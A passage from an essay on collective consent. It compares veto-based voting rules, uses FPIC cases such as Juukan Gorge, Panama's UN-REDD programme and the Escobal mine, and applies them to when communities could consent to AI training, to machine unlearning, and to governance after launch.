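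They suggest several sources of options, including a language model that answers from the perspective of randomly chosen voters. Using a model this way would be risky for small communities, because the simulated Koreans in Jang and colleagues' study reproduced differences between groups poorly. *Computing the proportional veto core* describes an older arrangement in which each voter proposes one option and the status quo is added to the list. This is fairer than letting the organiser write every option, but a majority could still coordinate to propose options that the minority hates.

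Before applying a veto rule, organisers could also remove every option that most people reject. In the example, this would remove the mocking policies and restore the figure to 11. It would not help if most people liked the additions.

Organisers have a lot of control over which statements participants vote on. Gelauff found that organisers wrote a median of 23 statements before opening a Polis conversation. They later rejected about 45 per cent of roughly 37,000 statements from participants, though much of that total comes from a few large conversations, and some of the rejected statements were presumably duplicates or abuse. Participants did not learn whether the organiser had accepted their statement. A Polis score does not depend directly on the number of statements, but the software forms its groups from votes on all the accepted ones. If no accepted statement concerns restricted stories,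 the software is less likely to find the people who care about those stories.

### Tests on 319 AI cases

Dong and colleagues tried the rules on 319 requests from OpenAI's CoVal dataset, in which participants could flag any of the four answers to each request as unacceptable. They counted an answer as approved unless someone flagged it, and left out requests with no flagged answers.

In 50 of the 319 cases, the majority threshold admitted at least one answer that a minority could have blocked with its standard veto budget. The disapproval veto core cannot do this by definition, but in 52 cases it admitted an answer with under half approval. More than half of the people judging each of those answers had marked it unacceptable. The approval-weighted veto core avoided both failures, but its definition rules them out, so this result is not evidence that people would find its decisions fair.

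Dong and colleagues looked at the least popular answer that each rule accepted for each request. In the median case, 80 per cent of participants approved that answer under the approval-weighted rule, compared with 71 per cent under the disapproval veto core and 69 per cent under the majority threshold. In 175 cases, at least one answer had no flags. The combined rule accepted only unflagged answers in all of these cases, but the approval-weighted rule accepted flagged answers in 132 of them.

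These figures probably overstate approval, because people who did not use an optional flag counted as consenting. Blocking was also difficult because there were only four answers. With four, a united group needs just over a quarter of the participants to block the answer it ranks last under the disapproval veto core, and just over a fifth under the approval-weighted version. A people making up a twentieth of the participants could not have blocked any answer alone.

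### What the formulas take as given

All these results assume that people answer truthfully, and Dong and colleagues leave strategic answers to later work. People can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose the 11 objectors actually rank recital ninth and another policy last. Under the disapproval veto core, they cannot block recital if they answer honestly, but they can if they all claim it is their last choice. They then lose their veto over the policy they like least, which does them no harm if that policy had no chance of being chosen.

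The rules also assume a fixed electorate, but choosing the electorate makes far more difference than choosing between two of the veto rules. Ten extra supporters of recital would defeat the 11 objectors under the disapproval veto core. The dispute over the Carmichael mine was largely about who was entitled to attend the meeting, and no formula for counting the votes could have settled it. The electorate matters even more for small peoples. If ten of a thousand participants belong to one people, they can block even their last choice only if there are more than 100 options, though they might have a strong veto in a vote of their own community.

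Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) raises another difficulty, because the right belongs to a people and the formulas start from individuals. Under a people's customs, one family may have authority over a story. That family would have no reason to care whether 89 people from elsewhere approve of the story's recital. A formula also can't show whether participants understood the proposal or had been threatened. Any of these rules would still produce a result from false inputs, such as the inflated attendance figures from the villages near Parsa.

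A veto core helps with accountability because the organiser can explain why each option was rejected by identifying a group whose objections block it, instead of pointing to a total. But if the group belongs to a persecuted faith, naming it could put its members in danger.

These rules could be more useful inside a community that already controls who votes and which options they vote on. In the Philippine example, organisers pooled the votes of two villages, which produced a 100 to 60 majority for a mine that one of the villages had rejected. If the villages had applied the approval-weighted rule to two options, the mine and no mine, the 60 objectors would have blocked the mine, because 60/100 is more than 1/2. But if the 100 supporters had refused to accept "no mine", they would have blocked that option too. The villages would have had to agree beforehand that the land would stay as it was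 if neither option passed.

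## When must consent be sought, and how long does it last?

A vote reflects what people want and know on the day they cast it. A mine may operate for decades afterward, and a developer may change an AI model several times a year. People's consent to the original plan may not cover these later changes.

### Consent in stages

Under free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), agreement must come before approval of a project, but the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples also wants consent to be "ongoing". The parties' agreement should state how long the project will last, include opportunities and requirements for review and renewal, and let the people take part in monitoring the project.

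The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), in *Free Prior and Informed Consent* (2016), sets out the stages of seeking consent for a development project. While identifying the project, the manager finds out which peoples it could affect and who represents them, and maps the land with them. While designing it, the manager explains the project in repeated discussions, seeks agreement and sets up a way to complain. The people and the manager monitor the agreement together during the work, and record the lessons at the end. A people may consent to one phase and refuse the next, and may withdraw consent at any stage.

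According to FAO, a people may reconsider its consent if the planned activities change or relevant new information emerges. Neither FAO nor the Expert Mechanism says how large a change must be. A reasonable test is whether the description that people relied on when they agreed is still accurate. A company that moves a fence by ten metres would pass, but the researchers who collected Havasupai blood to study diabetes and used it to study migration would not. The Expert Mechanism wants the people concerned to have a major role in judging whether and how much a project affects them. That would avoid the weakness of the International Finance Corporation's standard, under which companies usually made the first assessment.

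A right to withdraw consent at any stage is harder to accept for a mine than for an aid project. A charity that stops planting trees loses a season's work, but a mining company may borrow a billion dollars before it sells any ore. Few lenders would risk a vote closing the mine a year later. Under the Northern Territory's land rights act, owners who agree to exploration cannot stop a later mine, which favours the company. As a compromise, the agreement can list the events that reopen the decision, so that both sides know the risk in advance.

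### New finds at Juukan Gorge

The Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura (PKKP), two Aboriginal peoples, had no such clause to rely on. On 24 May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto destroyed two rock shelters on their country, at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia, to expand an iron ore mine. *A Way Forward* (2021), the final report of an Australian parliamentary inquiry, describes evidence of human occupation there going back 46,000 years.

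Rio Tinto's agreement with the PKKP required it to take all practicable measures to avoid sites of special significance. But the company, "acting reasonably", had the final say on what was practicable, and the PKKP's views were only one factor it could consider. In March 2013 it had four designs for the pit but did not present them to the PKKP. That October it drafted an application for the state's permission to damage the shelters and sent it to another Aboriginal corporation instead of the PKKP's own. The state gave permission in December.

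Reports in 2014 showed that the shelters were more important than anyone had known. Rio Tinto did not reopen the decision, and the PKKP's heritage manager, Heather Builth, described the company's response as "just silence". Rio Tinto's board later conceded in a review that, to meet its own aspirations on FPIC, the company should have discussed the findings more explicitly with the PKKP, especially whether the PKKP still consented.

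The two sides disagree about whether the PKKP knew the shelters would be damaged. Rio Tinto says it discussed the damage openly for years and that the PKKP supported the application at a meeting in July 2013. Builth says a mine manager told her in October 2019 that the shelters were in no danger, which the company denies. Even if Rio Tinto is right about the meeting, the PKKP gave its support before the 2014 reports, so that support did not cover the loss of shelters known to be this important.

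When the PKKP raised concerns on 15 May 2020, workers had loaded 226 of the 382 blast holes, and they loaded more over the following days. Rio Tinto removed seven charges. The PKKP say it did so to protect three other sites that it had no state permit to damage, and that it left the charges most likely to harm the shelters, which its permits covered.

The parliamentary committee called on Rio Tinto to stop using its existing permits until a review had confirmed that traditional owners had given free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), according to Mining Technology. Under a 2023 change to Western Australia's heritage law, a company must report new information about a site even after it has a permit, and the minister may then amend or revoke the permit. New finds therefore have a legal effect they lacked in 2014, but the minister, not the traditional owners, decides whether to change the permit.

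### Panama's Indigenous peoples leave a forest programme

A people has more power to withdraw when a project needs its continued cooperation. UN-REDD, a United Nations programme, helps countries prepare for schemes that reward them for protecting forests. In Panama it worked with COONAPIP, the national coordinating body for the country's seven Indigenous peoples and their 12 traditional representative structures.

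COONAPIP withdrew on 25 February 2013. It said the programme had failed to guarantee respect for Indigenous rights and full participation, and that its partners had broken agreements made while the programme was seeking approval. The programme stopped the next month, pending an independent investigation commissioned by UN-REDD.

Panama's environmental authority then negotiated a joint agenda with COONAPIP, whose general assembly approved it on 29 November. The programme reopened in December with revised goals and an extension to June 2015. COONAPIP had used withdrawal to renegotiate, in a dispute that lasted about ten months. COONAPIP's position was strong because the programme could hardly claim Indigenous participation without it. The work was also still preparatory, so stopping it cost much less than closing a mine would have.

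### A consultation after the mine had opened

The Escobal silver mine in Guatemala opened in 2014 without the consent of the local Indigenous people, the Xinka, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Guatemala*. *Indigenous group says 'no' to Pan American's Escobal mine in Guatemala* (2025) reports that the mine produced about 20 million ounces of silver a year until it was suspended in 2017. In September 2018 the Constitutional Court confirmed the suspension and ordered the state to consult the Xinka. The consultation began in 2020, six years after the mine opened.

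On 8 May 2025 the Xinka Parliament (2025) announced that the Xinka do not consent to the mine. It said that the water table had fallen by at least 100 metres between 2013 and 2023, about 50 springs had dried up, and the mine had destroyed sacred places. It also cited a health ministry study that found arsenic above the permitted limit in drinking water.

The late start makes some of these claims harder to settle. The court ordered the health study only after the mine opened, so the study alone cannot show how much arsenic was in the water before then. Consultation at the proper time would have given both sides a reason to measure it.

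The mine has stayed shut, but a court had suspended it before the refusal, so it is hard to say what the refusal has achieved. The mine's owner, Pan American Silver (2025), reports that Guatemala's mining ministry met the Xinka Parliament on 29 July 2025 to discuss the concerns in its statement, and that further meetings followed. In May 2026 the company reported that the consultation was continuing, that the ministry had given no schedule for concluding it and that there was no date for a restart (Pan American Silver, 2026). The campaign group Earthworks complains in *One year later we're still waiting for Pan American Silver to acknowledge the Xinka People's decision* that the company has never publicly recognised the refusal. Opponents have monitored mine traffic around the clock for nearly nine years.

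The ministry may have procedural reasons to continue, since it has to complete the consultation the court ordered. But a "yes" would probably have nearly ended the process, while the "no" has led to more meetings. If a consultation can end only in agreement, the side that can wait longer has the advantage. The parties could avoid this by agreeing at the start on what will end the process and how long a refusal will last. The Northern Territory's five-year rule sets how long a refusal lasts.

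### When could an AI developer ask?

A developer makes decisions about a model at five main points, and a community could have a say at each.

| Point | What the community could decide | Existing schemes | How easily it could withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Whether a developer may copy its recordings and texts | Te Hiku Media's licences and similar community controls | Easily, until training starts |
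| Pre-training, in which the model learns from a large body of text | Whether a general model may learn from them | None of the developers' schemes | With great difficulty |
| Behaviour training | Which rules shape the model's answers | Anthropic's 2023 experiment; OpenAI's 2025 study, through the Model Spec | Fairly easily, if the developer agrees |
| Release | Whether a feature goes live, and for whom | None of the developers' schemes | Easily for an online feature, but not for downloaded copies |
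| Update | Whether the earlier terms still fit | OpenAI's public feedback; Anthropic's talks about rewriting its constitution | It depends on what changed |

The developers' schemes mostly concern behaviour, and they begin after the developer has collected the text and trained a model on it. The developer can still decide what a rule about tone should say at that stage, but a people that objects to the use of its stories as training data can no longer prevent it, much as the Escobal consultation came too late to prevent the mine.

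Seeking consent for every update can be impractical. If a people needs two months to reach a decision and a developer releases four versions a year, deciding on every version would take eight months of the year. FAO's criteria help reduce the number of decisions. Suppose the people has allowed a model to retell twelve stories for two years. A faster version that tells the same stories to the same users needs no new decision, but the developer would have to ask again before releasing a version that performs them in a synthetic voice resembling an elder's, because nobody described that when the people agreed.

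Some changes in a model's behavior are accidental. For example, training it to be more helpful might make it more likely to tell stories it used to withhold. The developer could therefore run the community's own test questions on each new version and report the results before release.

### Why a model cannot simply give the stories back

If the community withdraws its permission after pre-training, the developer can delete the recordings but not their influence on the model, because training has spread that influence across the billions of numbers, or parameters, that make up the model.

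*Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain material. The surest method is to retrain the model without the stories, which can cost many millions of dollars for a leading model. Cheaper methods adjust the finished model until it stops producing the material, but they may only hide it.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). They tested unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities. After unlearning, the models retained an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge the methods were meant to remove. When the researchers rounded the models' parameters to four bits each, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83 per cent. The methods had changed the parameters so little that rounding reversed much of the change.

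More thorough removal is possible but takes a lot of computing. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues added noise to a copy of an unlearned model, then trained the copy to imitate the original's answers. On small artificial tasks, this worked about as well as training a model without the unwanted material and needed 60 to 80 per cent as much computing.

Leaving material out from the beginning seems more reliable. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Those models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text. The study concerned weapons, but it suggests that a community that refuses before pre-training gets much better protection than one that withdraws afterwards.

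A developer can also plan for withdrawal. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, lets each data owner train a separate module on its own data without handing the data over, and the operator can later remove that module without retraining the rest. A community could withdraw recordings this way, although the shared part of the model might still contain the same stories from public websites. These results all date from 2025, and newer methods may do better.

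A rule in a model specification is much easier to revoke, because the developer keeps it as a separate text. The developer can delete the rule, put a new one in the instructions that accompany each conversation, and repeat the behaviour training, which usually takes far less computing than pre-training. The old behaviour may persist until that training finishes. Even if a new rule forbids the model from telling a story, the story remains in the parameters, and a determined user may be able to extract it.

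A developer could honestly promise withdrawal in steps. It would block the stories at once, delete its copies and leave the stories out of the next model's pre-training. It would also have to avoid training the new model on text the old one had written, since that text could contain the stories. The withdrawal would be complete when the developer retired the old model.

### Who governs the system after launch?

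Somebody has to check that the developer keeps such promises, but participation often ends before that work begins. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD.AI website by a researcher on a New York University team, cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects, most of which consulted communities only on narrow details of implementation. During fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, the researcher found that even highly participatory processes often ended at launch, and control returned to whoever had built or commissioned the system. The essay doesn't give the number of systems that followed this pattern.

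The team is trying other arrangements. In Malawi, the team and local partners are building a system for reporting crises by voice, and they intend community councils to oversee its data, model updates and deployment. With Kalinga State University in the Philippines, the team is developing a way for Indigenous communities to control how others digitise and use their traditional knowledge. The researcher calls both projects early-stage experiments, so they do not yet show that such councils can stop an update they dislike.

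A council with continuing control may be too slow during a flood, when a crisis system needs an urgent change. It could decide in advance which changes the operator may make alone, and review those changes afterwards. Travel, translation and payments to participants in Malawi also cost more than a typical AI development budget allows, and short-term grants may run out while the system is still in use. An agreement could require the developer to fund the council for as long as the system operates, and end the developer's permission if the payments stop.
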